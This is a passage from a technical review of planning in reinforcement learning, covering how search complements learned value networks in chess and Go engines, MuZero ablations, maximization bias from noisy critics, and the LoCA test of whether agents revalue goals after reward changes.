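Search adds 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. By the usual formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 94 per cent against its value network alone. The networks have therefore stored a lot of chess knowledge, but search still finds much that they miss.

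The transformer learned from 15.3 billion move values that Stockfish computed for positions from 10 million human games. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against human opponents in fast online games. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved the rest by remembering them. Stockfish computes its values by comparing later moves and replies, so a network that predicts them well also captures much of what later choices are worth.

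Ruoss and colleagues found a weakness in how their network played positions that were already won. The training data gave every forced win the same value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or ten, so several moves could look equally good. The network sometimes switched between different ways of winning instead of finishing the game. Each move kept the win available, but the network occasionally failed to win because of the delay. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had a predicted win chance above 99 per cent.

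Later work made such networks stronger. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed the training loss, which raised the transformer's puzzle score to match that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues adopted that loss. They also acknowledge that a newer Leela design, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), outperforms networks like theirs with less computation. But the strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the table's.

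How much a network can store also depends on the task. MuZero played Atari games well using only its policy network, and Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that this network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In Go, longer searches improved play much more than in Atari, and those gains persisted throughout training.

### Teaching a language model to search

A network can learn how to search as well as the results of search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the model can write out the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each, so it serves as world model, critic and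 policy at once.

In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and gets every position and value from the language model. The value of a leaf is the highest value the model gives to any move from that position, so each evaluation already includes a maximum over the next choice. The model's chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are estimates, because the versions with search were too slow for the time limits on which the rating scale is based. Playing strength also rose steadily with more simulations in Chess960 and Connect Four.

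In internal search, the language model writes out the whole search itself. Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model to produce them. Each tree lists a few candidate moves, the positions they lead to and the values found there, and ends with the chosen move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. On existing game positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time, and it played better when it could write larger trees. In one example, it first rated the wrong move highest, but it found the only winning move after writing out the lines one step further.

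In this second case, training has stored a method, which the model uses to work out new values when it acts. Those values still depend on stored estimates where the written tree ends. Schultz and colleagues also needed strong game engines to label the training data, and they note that it is unclear how to design good value functions for general conversation.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some networks learn to plan without imitating a search algorithm. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

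The agent has no explicit model and runs no search algorithm, but its network has an internal memory that it updates three times before each action. Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. They looked for plans in this memory in three ways.

First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

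Second, they edited the memory to test whether the plans affected behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' directions to the memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the path to take. When they edited the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they edited. Random edits of the same size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, still much more often than random edits.

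Third, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plans in its memory then matched its later actions more accurately. The agent's ability to solve more levels with this extra time also emerged during training together with the plans.

These results are good evidence that the agent computes a plan when it acts, and that the plan guides its behaviour. Like Alver and Precup's grid experiments, they don't measure option value, because the agent sees the whole board and nothing happens at random. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether agents learn to plan in general.

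### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network normally guides a tree search, but it can also choose a move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents future moves during that pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network had learned from searches by an earlier version of Leela.

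In these puzzles, the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the first move's landing square. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

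This evidence concerns a single line of play in difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz's follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, although this varies a lot between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer Leela network and found largely separate pathways for different candidate moves. In one position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the mating move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced this to an excessive emphasis on defence.

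Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common. They read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working in these cases. The later layers shifted towards safer moves, but 87 per cent of the solutions required a sacrifice. Adjusting the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 72 per cent of the lost solutions in a separate set of puzzles, but also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

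When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's usual training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of the visits on average, so the errors did not come from the training targets. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's critic rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The full engine found the right moves with enough search, but it needed more simulations because the last layer gave those moves a low prior.

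### Telling a stored value from a computed one

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it plays, so in one sense everything it does is stored. But it is useful to distinguish between storing a general estimate, such as "sacrifices are usually bad", and storing a procedure for working out what follows from the position on the board. Leela's network has both, and the general estimate sometimes overrides the procedure's result.

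Playing strength doesn't show whether a network has stored results or learned a procedure. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer might solve a puzzle by recognizing a pattern or by working through the moves, and it would get the same score either way. Improving with more computing time is better evidence that a network has learned a procedure, but many networks can't use extra time.

The most direct test is to change a fact that the value depends on, allow no further training, and see whether the choice changes correctly. This works best when the change creates a situation unlike those in training, because a stored pattern may cover familiar variations. Bush and colleagues show examples where walls appear or disappear during a level and the Sokoban agent revises its plan. They also edited the plan directly, which tests whether the plan causes the change in behaviour.

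A change in reward is a harder test. If the payoff for waiting drops but the network doesn't receive the payoff as input, it will keep waiting, however well it can compute which move matches the signal. The Sokoban agent and Leela's policy network have the same limitation, because neither receives a description of what counts as success. They can compute a new route to their goal, but the goal's value is stored in their weights.

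## How much does search correct a poor critic in practice?

MuZero learns from its own searches, so a search can correct the critic in two ways. It can improve the action the agent is about to take, or it can improve the training data and targets so that the networks need less correction later. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by removing parts of MuZero's search and measuring how much reward the agent lost.

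### Removing search from MuZero

Full MuZero uses search to compute its policy targets and to choose actions, both while gathering training data and in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of the agent on eight tasks: two Atari games, the maze game Minipacman, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three simulated control tasks. They ran each version ten times per task and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100 per cent.

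| Policy targets | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| One-step search | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Full search during training raised the median score by 43.6 points, and search during the test added another 9.7. About four fifths of the benefit was therefore already in the networks before the test.

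Searching for better actions during training helped almost as much as searching for better targets, because better actions lead the agent to states it would otherwise rarely see. Better targets helped more in Sokoban, Go and a control task with a running robot, while better actions helped more in the Atari games, Minipacman and the other two control tasks.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited search to two steps during training, the policy prior still became reasonably strong, even in Sokoban and Go. This use of shallow search resembles Dyna's relaxation planning. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot (a task in which the agent swings up a double pendulum), but hurt in Minipacman.

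Most of the tasks involve little or no randomness, so these scores are better evidence about when search helps than about whether it correctly values keeping options open.

### Searching longer, or with a perfect model

Hamrick and colleagues also tested the trained agents on every task except Go, varying only the amount of search. The agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with the usual budget of 10 to 50 simulations than with no search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget. Across all their experiments, only Acrobot and Go gained strongly from search at test time.

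Replacing the learned model with the real simulator, to test whether model errors were the problem, raised the score by a median of only about 2 points over the usual agent. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator contains information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again, so a realistic model could not gain as much.

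One experiment replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper. The breadth-first version ignored the policy prior, backed up the highest value it found and took the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, an agent that used five simulations to try each of the five actions once, then picked the one that led to the highest-rated position, played much worse than the policy prior alone.

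The simulator predicts the result of every move correctly, so the errors must have come from the critic. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the critic is least accurate for moves the agent rarely makes. Tree search with a prior mostly avoids those moves, while breadth-first search includes them all and then picks the highest estimate. The experiment changed the prior and the backup rule together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but we have a general reason to expect the backup rule to cause errors.

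### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

A short calculation gives the size of maximization bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimates of them, X and Y, have independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term is 0 on average. The difference X − Y is normal with a standard deviation of √2, and the average size of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected maximum is therefore

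½ · √2 · √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

The expected maximum is 1.54 for ten actions and about 2.5 for a hundred. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the bias.

This is the formula for option value, with the critic's errors in place of events. Variation in events adds real value because the agent can observe what happened and choose accordingly, but the agent gains nothing by choosing the highest estimate when the variation comes from the critic's errors.

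The bias can reverse a decision. Suppose settling is worth exactly 6, and waiting leads to a state where every move is worth 5. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, backing up the maximum gives waiting an average value of 5.56 with two moves and 6.54 with ten. The eight extra moves are enough to make the agent wait, even though they don't increase what it can earn.

False option value is largest when the later actions are about equally good, and it almost disappears when one is clearly best. If a matching move is worth 10 and any other move 0, errors of this size will hardly ever change which estimate is highest.

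When the critic is poor, searching over more candidates can make the results worse. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this effect in language models that solve problems using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions at each step. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) summarizes the finding that the largest useful number of candidates depends on the value function's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the real differences between candidates with the errors in their scores.

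Averaging predicted values gives MuZero some protection against a poor critic. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. The pictures grew blurrier as the model predicted further ahead, and the predicted values drifted too. In Go, however, the average of 15 or 30 predicted values along a line of play was much more accurate than a single prediction, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

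In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction. Likewise, if a critic overrates every position that follows waiting, averaging their estimated values won't reduce the error in the value of keeping the choice open.

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations. With more search, MuZero's performance kept improving in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and stayed the same in Pong, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations. They also examined the impossible positions that MuZero's search can reach after a game has ended. In one Gomoku tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value barely changed. Values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, so these positions did little harm.

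### An option the agent has never used

Learned models, like critics, are less reliable for unusual actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* tests MuZero's model in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, and in Breakout and a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. It compares the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, from each sampled state. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error.

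The pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and its data less varied. Models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This makes it hard for search to find a much better policy, because the model may not predict that it is better.

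To isolate the model's effect, the researchers replaced the critic's leaf values with the results of random play inside the model, then replaced the policy prior with a uniform one. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior and enough simulations, the search improved on the prior's own play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a search with the true model. In Breakout, it never beat the prior.

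The policy prior keeps the search away from rarely used options, where the model and the critic are least reliable, but it also stops the search from discovering that one of them is good and worth keeping open. A low prior may mean that the agent tried an option and did badly, or that it hardly tried it, and the search treats both cases alike. More simulations can't fully resolve this, because they depend on the same scarce data.

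However, a critic is not always worse on rare cases. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, studied character selection in the video game Heroes of the Storm, where two teams take turns picking ten heroes from a pool of 90 before the match. They trained a critic on 1.94 million recorded drafts to predict the winner, and used tree search to pick heroes. Of the teams the search picked, 63 per cent included three heroes who had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the data, compared with only 5 per cent of human teams.

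The critic was then checked against 260,539 later games between people. It had rated some combinations of heroes higher than their separate strengths would explain. About 92 per cent of that extra value appeared in the results of rare teams, compared with 87 per cent for common ones. The clearest error was a version of maximization bias known as the winner's curse. The critic overrated the teams it scored highest by about 1.4 percentage points of win probability, whether they were rare or common.

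Segan and colleagues also built simulated games in which they knew every team's true strength. In these games, a perfect critic would have improved the search's result by 1.6 points. Forbidding rare combinations during play, which was meant to prevent the critic's errors, worsened the result by 2.2 to 2.7 points, so the rule did more harm than the errors.

The search had stayed close to the data, though. Most of its rare combinations had appeared between 10 and 24 times, and only one of 17,200 teams contained a combination that had never appeared. A critic can plausibly estimate the value of a new mix of familiar heroes from what it has learned about each hero. It has much less information when an option leads to an entirely new state, such as the one after the signal for an agent that has always settled.

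### When the planner and the critic follow different policies

A planner can also prevent its own critic from improving. TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated robots, scores hundreds of short action sequences with a learned model and adds the critic's value estimate for the state where each sequence ends. The critic estimates the return the policy prior would get, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, so the critic's training targets depend on actions that may be missing from that data.

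*TD-M(PC)²* compares the critic's estimates with the prior's actual returns. The estimates were 15 per cent too high for a simple hopping robot with 4 action dimensions (separate numbers the agent sets at each step), 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159 per cent too high for a running humanoid with 61.

An agent usually corrects an overestimate when it receives less reward than its critic predicted, but planning can delay this correction. The paper gives a small example with two final states, one of which the critic overrates. From one starting point, a one-step search correctly leads the agent to the other final state, which gives a reward of 10. Since the agent never visits the overrated state, the error remains and causes the search to choose wrongly when the agent starts somewhere else. An agent that followed its critic directly would have visited the overrated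 state at once and corrected the estimate.

A planner can still perform well if the critic overrates everything by the same large amount. Adding 3 to every leaf value doesn't change which of several plans looks best if they all continue the episode. But it can change the agent's choice when one of the actions ends the episode, because that action has no leaf value to inflate. If waiting is really worth 4 and the critic adds 3, the agent will value waiting at 7 and turn down a settlement of 6. An inflated critic would then bias the agent towards keeping options open, even if the critic's error wasn't specific to them.

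The paper's remedy is to train the policy prior to stay close to the actions the planner took. This brought the critic's estimates much closer to the actual returns and more than doubled the average score on 14 humanoid tasks.

Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, separate the critic's error into two parts:

critic − planner's return = (critic − prior's return) + (prior's return − planner's return)

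The first part is the critic's error about the policy it is meant to evaluate. The second part is negative whenever the planner acts better than the prior. If the prior flips a coin after the signal and the planner always matches the signal, even a perfect critic of the prior would value waiting at 5, although the agent would earn 10.

BMPC and BOOM, two successors to TD-MPC2, reduce the second part by training the prior to imitate the planner. On the running humanoid, BMPC's critic still had an average error of 55 to 82 per cent of the planner's return at three points in training, while BOOM's fell from 69 to 29 per cent. Ye and Elsheikh blame the shape of the prior, a bell curve around a single action. A planner might pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in another, and a bell curve can't represent both choices without also covering the obstacle between them.

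With a diffusion model in place of the bell curve, the planner could represent several separate groups of actions. The critic's error fell from 51 to below 7 per cent, and the average return on seven humanoid tasks was 12 per cent higher than BOOM's. On a task with a running dog, the older methods were already fairly accurate, with final errors of about 5 and 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the new method. The error figures leave out the direction of the error, so they don't show how often the critics undervalued the planner's later choices.

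*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports underestimates in a test where BMPC's much stronger policy controlled the running dog while TD-MPC2's critic valued its actions. A critic trained without the planner gave nearly every episode the same value, which was far too low. A critic trained with the planner gave values that were still too low but much closer, probably because the planner tries many random action sequences and so finds some of the better actions. Both critics made the coin-flipper's mistake in a more realistic setting, and planning during training reduced it.

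### What search adds at test time in newer agents

Hamrick and colleagues found a small gain from search at test time, but this result does not hold for every agent. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with and without its planner on 103 control tasks from four benchmarks. They also trained a small network to imitate the planner.

| Benchmark | With planner | Policy prior alone | Network that imitates the planner |
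|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (success rate) | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (success rate) | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The planner made little difference in Meta-World but a large one in DMControl and MyoSuite. Results in ManiSkill2 varied so much between tasks that its averages are very uncertain. The gains were probably larger than MuZero's partly because MuZero's policy prior is trained to imitate its searches, while TD-MPC2's is not. The network trained to imitate the planner closed most of the gap in MyoSuite but only about a quarter of it in DMControl, so some of what planning adds is also hard for a network to learn by imitation.

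Goh and colleagues then let the agent use the fast network in familiar states and the planner in unfamiliar ones. In DMControl, one version of this agent matched the full planner with less than half the delay per step. When they disturbed the robots, the agent kept 95 per cent of the full planner's return. Planning can therefore be useful in moderately unfamiliar states, even though models are less accurate there.

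A search also needs a critic that can tell good plans from bad ones. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) describes a test with models that predict future images as well as actions. The researchers took 64 situations from four tasks, generated 16 candidate plans for each and ran every plan to the end. Choosing a plan at random succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time, and choosing by learned value succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing a successful plan whenever there was one would have succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time. The choice of plan mattered in only 13 of the situations, where some plans succeeded and others failed, and the critic helped little in those.

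### Levels the agent has never seen

Search might be more valuable in a new environment, where the agent's stored estimates fit less well. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on unseen levels, with scores scaled so that 1 is the highest possible.

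MuZero scored 0.50, and a Q-learning agent with the same network design scored 0.36. A third agent learned a model as MuZero does but trained and acted by Q-learning, without search, and scored 0.45. Nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came with learning a model, which probably gave the network a better internal description of the game. In this comparison, planning accounts for at most the remaining 0.05, which includes the effect of search during both training and testing.

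Training MuZero to predict its own future hidden states raised its score to 0.64, a larger improvement than planning had brought. Decoded images from a similar variant, trained to reconstruct the screen, suggest why. This variant kept details such as the position of the player's character for several steps, while standard MuZero quickly lost them. Search can't value a choice correctly if the model has lost the details that the choice depends on.

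Hamrick and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new kinds of maze. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. At 3,125 simulations, performance began to fall even with the real simulator, because a search that large relies more on estimates for moves the agent would rarely make.

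## Do planning agents revalue the means when the rewards change?

Unseen levels change a game's layout but not what earns reward. An agent that treats something as a means to a reward should also value it less when that reward falls. In the settle-or-wait example, the agent should stop waiting once a matching move earns a reward of 4 instead of 10, without having to learn this by waiting many more times.

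In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which measures whether an agent that discovers a lower reward in one place changes its behaviour everywhere else.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. At first, reaching T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays anything. A small zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters this zone can't leave it. The test has three phases:

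1. The agent trains in the whole environment until it has learned it thoroughly. From most places, the best policy leads to T1.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent again starts in places from which it can reach both goals. From most of them, it should now go to T2.

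The agent gets no signal that anything has changed, but by the end of phase 2 it has had enough experience to adapt. It could have learned the way to T2 in phase 1 and the new reward at T1 in phase 2, and it only has to combine them. A Q-learning or Sarsa agent can't combine them. Phase 2 corrects its action values inside the zone, but its action values everywhere else still reflect a trip that ends with a reward of 4.

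Van Seijen and colleagues used a grid of 25 by 4 cells and a discount factor of 0.97. Since 0.97²² is just over one half, a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps. In phase 1, heading for T1 is therefore best from almost every cell. After the change, T2's reward is twice T1's, so the best direction reverses almost everywhere.

To score an agent, they paused its training at regular intervals in phase 3, started it near the middle of the grid and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The score is

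regret = sum over evaluations of (1 − f) · Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that goes to T2 from the first evaluation onwards has a regret of 0. The table gives the average regret over ten runs, in thousands of steps, along with the regret of agents that learned the changed task from scratch.

| Method | Learning from scratch | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
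| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa, with each reward passed back over many steps | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Learned model, one update of the current state per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Learned model, full value iteration at every step | 7.29 | 0 |

With full value iteration, the agent uses what it learns about T1 to update values across the whole grid before it leaves the zone. When van Seijen and colleagues made the agent learn its model ten times more slowly, its regret was still 0, although learning from scratch then took 78,790 steps. The test therefore distinguishes good planning from fast learning.

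The agent that updates only its current state has an equally good model. It does much better than Sarsa because it corrects its values as it moves in phase 3, but it starts that phase with old values for states outside the zone.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which a weak engine has to get a cart up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest. MuZero's regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12 across its six reported settings, which was always better than Sarsa's 7.30 but never reached the ideal of 0. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made no substantial difference.

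### Three planners that differ in one detail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, pointed out that the regret partly measures the wrong thing, because in phase 3 the agent can visit the whole environment again and almost any learning algorithm will eventually correct itself. They therefore also evaluated agents during phase 2, while training was still confined to the zone around T1. They call an agent adaptive if its average return from starting points across the environment is close to the best possible in both phases.

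They compared three planners on the same grid, where each move now had a 25 per cent chance of going in a random direction. All three learned a table of predictions and updated one stored value per time step:

- The first planner predicted one step ahead and updated a state chosen at random from the whole grid.
- The second also predicted one step ahead, but updated the state it was in.
- The third updated a random state, but its model predicted two steps ahead.

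All three planners learned the first task about equally well, but only the first adapted in phase 2. The other two did even worse than Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while these two planners mostly moved back and forth between the goals and collected nothing.

### Why stale values can survive a search

A planner can get stuck like this in a corridor. Suppose T1 is at the left end and T2 is 20 steps to the right, with the 19 cells between them numbered from T1. Cells 1 and 2 form the zone around T1. In phase 1 the agent learns that cell d is worth 4 · 0.97^(d−1), so cells 3, 4 and 5 are worth 3.76, 3.65 and 3.54. In phase 2 it corrects the values of cells 1 and 2 to 1 and 0.97 but leaves the others unchanged.

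Now the agent starts in cell 4 and looks one step ahead. Moving left appears to be worth 0.97 · 3.76 = 3.65 and moving right 0.97 · 3.54 = 3.43, so it moves left. In cell 3, another step left is worth only 0.94, because the agent has corrected cell 2. Moving right appears to be worth 3.54, so it goes back to cell 4. If its values are frozen, as they are during evaluation, it will move back and forth between the two cells forever. Its model is correct throughout, but it uses stale leaf values, which are stored estimates from before the change.

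Searching further ahead helps little. A 17-move search from cell 3 reaches T2 and correctly values the trip at 1.23. But it also evaluates pacing for 17 moves and ending in cell 4, which appears to be worth more because the stale leaf value of 3.65 gives 3.65 · 0.97¹⁷ = 2.18. Each extra step of pacing lowers this false estimate by only 3 per cent, so the agent has to search 37 moves ahead before the trip to T2 has the higher value. At that depth, a search that followed every sequence of left and right moves separately could have up to 137 billion sequences to evaluate.

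A background planner can get the same result with far less work by using Sutton's relaxation planning. If it updates all 17 cells outside the zone in each round, every value is correct after 37 rounds, or 629 one-step updates. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, Phase 2 lasted 50,000 steps, enough for the successful planner to update each cell of the grid about 500 times, far more than the 37 needed here.

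Background planning that refreshes stored values everywhere can adapt when a shallow search that relies on an outdated critic can't. This is surprising to anyone who expects stored values to be the ones that go out of date. But storing values helps only if the planner also updates states it isn't visiting, since the planner that updated only its current state also stored its results and still failed.

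### Why MuZero may relearn old values

Wan and colleagues suggest that MuZero has a similar problem because of the way it trains its critic:

1. In phase 1, MuZero searches at every position and saves the value that the search finds.
2. In phase 2, it saves new and lower values, but only for positions inside the zone.
3. It keeps training its critic on old recordings from outside the zone. The targets for these positions combine recorded rewards with saved search values, and it computed both when T1 still paid 4.
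4. The critic therefore keeps relearning the old values, which the search uses as leaf values when the agent is outside the zone again.

This would explain why more simulations made so little difference. A trip to either goal in Mountain Car takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, so a tree of 50 or 100 nodes will rarely reach the changed reward. But Wan and colleagues inferred this cause from MuZero's design and did not test it by changing the value targets. MuZero Reanalyze might do better because its value targets use a more recent critic, but those targets would still include some recorded rewards with the old value of 4.

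### Predictions tied to the old policy

The planner with the two-step model failed for a different reason. Its model predicts where the agent will be two steps after taking an action, but the second step depends on the policy the agent followed when it collected the data. In phase 1 that policy led to T1.

In the corridor, suppose the agent steps right from cell 10 and then returns to its usual policy, which takes it left. After these two steps it is back in cell 10, so the model learns that moving right from cell 10 leads to cell 10. It learns the same for nearly every other cell. Apart from the occasional random move, its predictions contain no route to T2, so the planner would not find one even with perfect reward predictions and thousands of updates to every value. The confounded model in Rezende and colleagues' bear example has a related flaw.

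Van Seijen and colleagues measured the regret of agents with such models on their own grid. When the agents learned the task from scratch, predicting further ahead reduced regret from 42.98 with a one-step model to 40.25 with two steps and 34.51 with five. After phases 1 and 2, the order reversed, with regrets of 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77, so the five-step model gained nothing from the earlier training. Van Seijen and colleagues think that MuZero's dependence on its old policy may also explain its imperfect score, which is compatible with Wan and colleagues' account of the stale targets.

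### When the reward model is out of date

PlaNet and DreamerV2 also failed the test, even though PlaNet plans when it acts and DreamerV2 plans in the background. Wan and colleagues tested both on a simulated two-joint arm that the agent sees only as an image. The agent earns reward for each step that the arm's tip stays on one of two targets in opposite corners.

Both agents learn their models from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws at random. Wan and colleagues tried two ways of handling the buffer:

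- **Keeping everything.** The buffer still held many examples of the old reward at T1, so the model's prediction stayed too high. In a later run of this test with DreamerV2, the predicted reward was about 2.5. The true reward was 1, but 2.5 is more than T2's reward of 2, so T1 still looked like the better target.
- **Clearing the buffer at the change.** The model now learned the correct reward at T1. But it trained almost entirely on experience from the zone, and its reward predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in neural networks, where training on new data overwrites what the network learned from old data.

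Neither agent adapted with either method. PlaNet's failure is more informative about decision-time planning because PlaNet has no critic that could become outdated. It recomputed the value of each plan, but it used a faulty reward model, so the values were wrong.

Wan and colleagues got a version of Dyna to adapt in Mountain Car. It used a linear model in which each input affects only a few others, so learning about T1 barely disturbed what it had learned about T2. The original linear Dyna planned from artificial states that never occur in the task, and it failed. The modified version planned from states it had visited and came close to the best possible return in phase 2, even when half of its moves were random.

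The modified version needed a large memory of visited states. With a small memory, states from the zone soon filled it, and the planner stopped making updates for the rest of the environment. The planner could safely use old states because it took only the states from memory and predicted the rewards with its current model.

When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent no longer adapted well, even with the best settings they found. Like DreamerV2, it either learned from outdated rewards or forgot T2. With longer training in phase 2, its model eventually forgot T2's reward altogether.

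### Revaluation in animals and people

LoCA takes its main idea from devaluation experiments in psychology. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses when no food arrives. If the rat presses less, it is using the food's current value, but if it presses as before, it is acting from habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often model goal-directed behaviour as planning and habits as model-free learning, but that recent accounts tie habits to repetition instead. Habits are also hard to produce deliberately. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues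 to create them through extra training.

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a two-step task for people in which each first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other. If a choice leads to its less likely situation and a reward follows, a model-free learner repeats that choice, while a planner switches to the choice that usually leads to that situation. People showed signs of both. Ida Momennejad and colleagues later found that people adjust better to changed rewards than to changed connections between states. In a subsequent brain-imaging study, her group linked signs of replay during rest to better revaluation afterwards. Such replay is closer to Dyna's background planning than to a search at the moment of choice, so people may do some of their revaluing in advance.

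### Forgetting only what has changed

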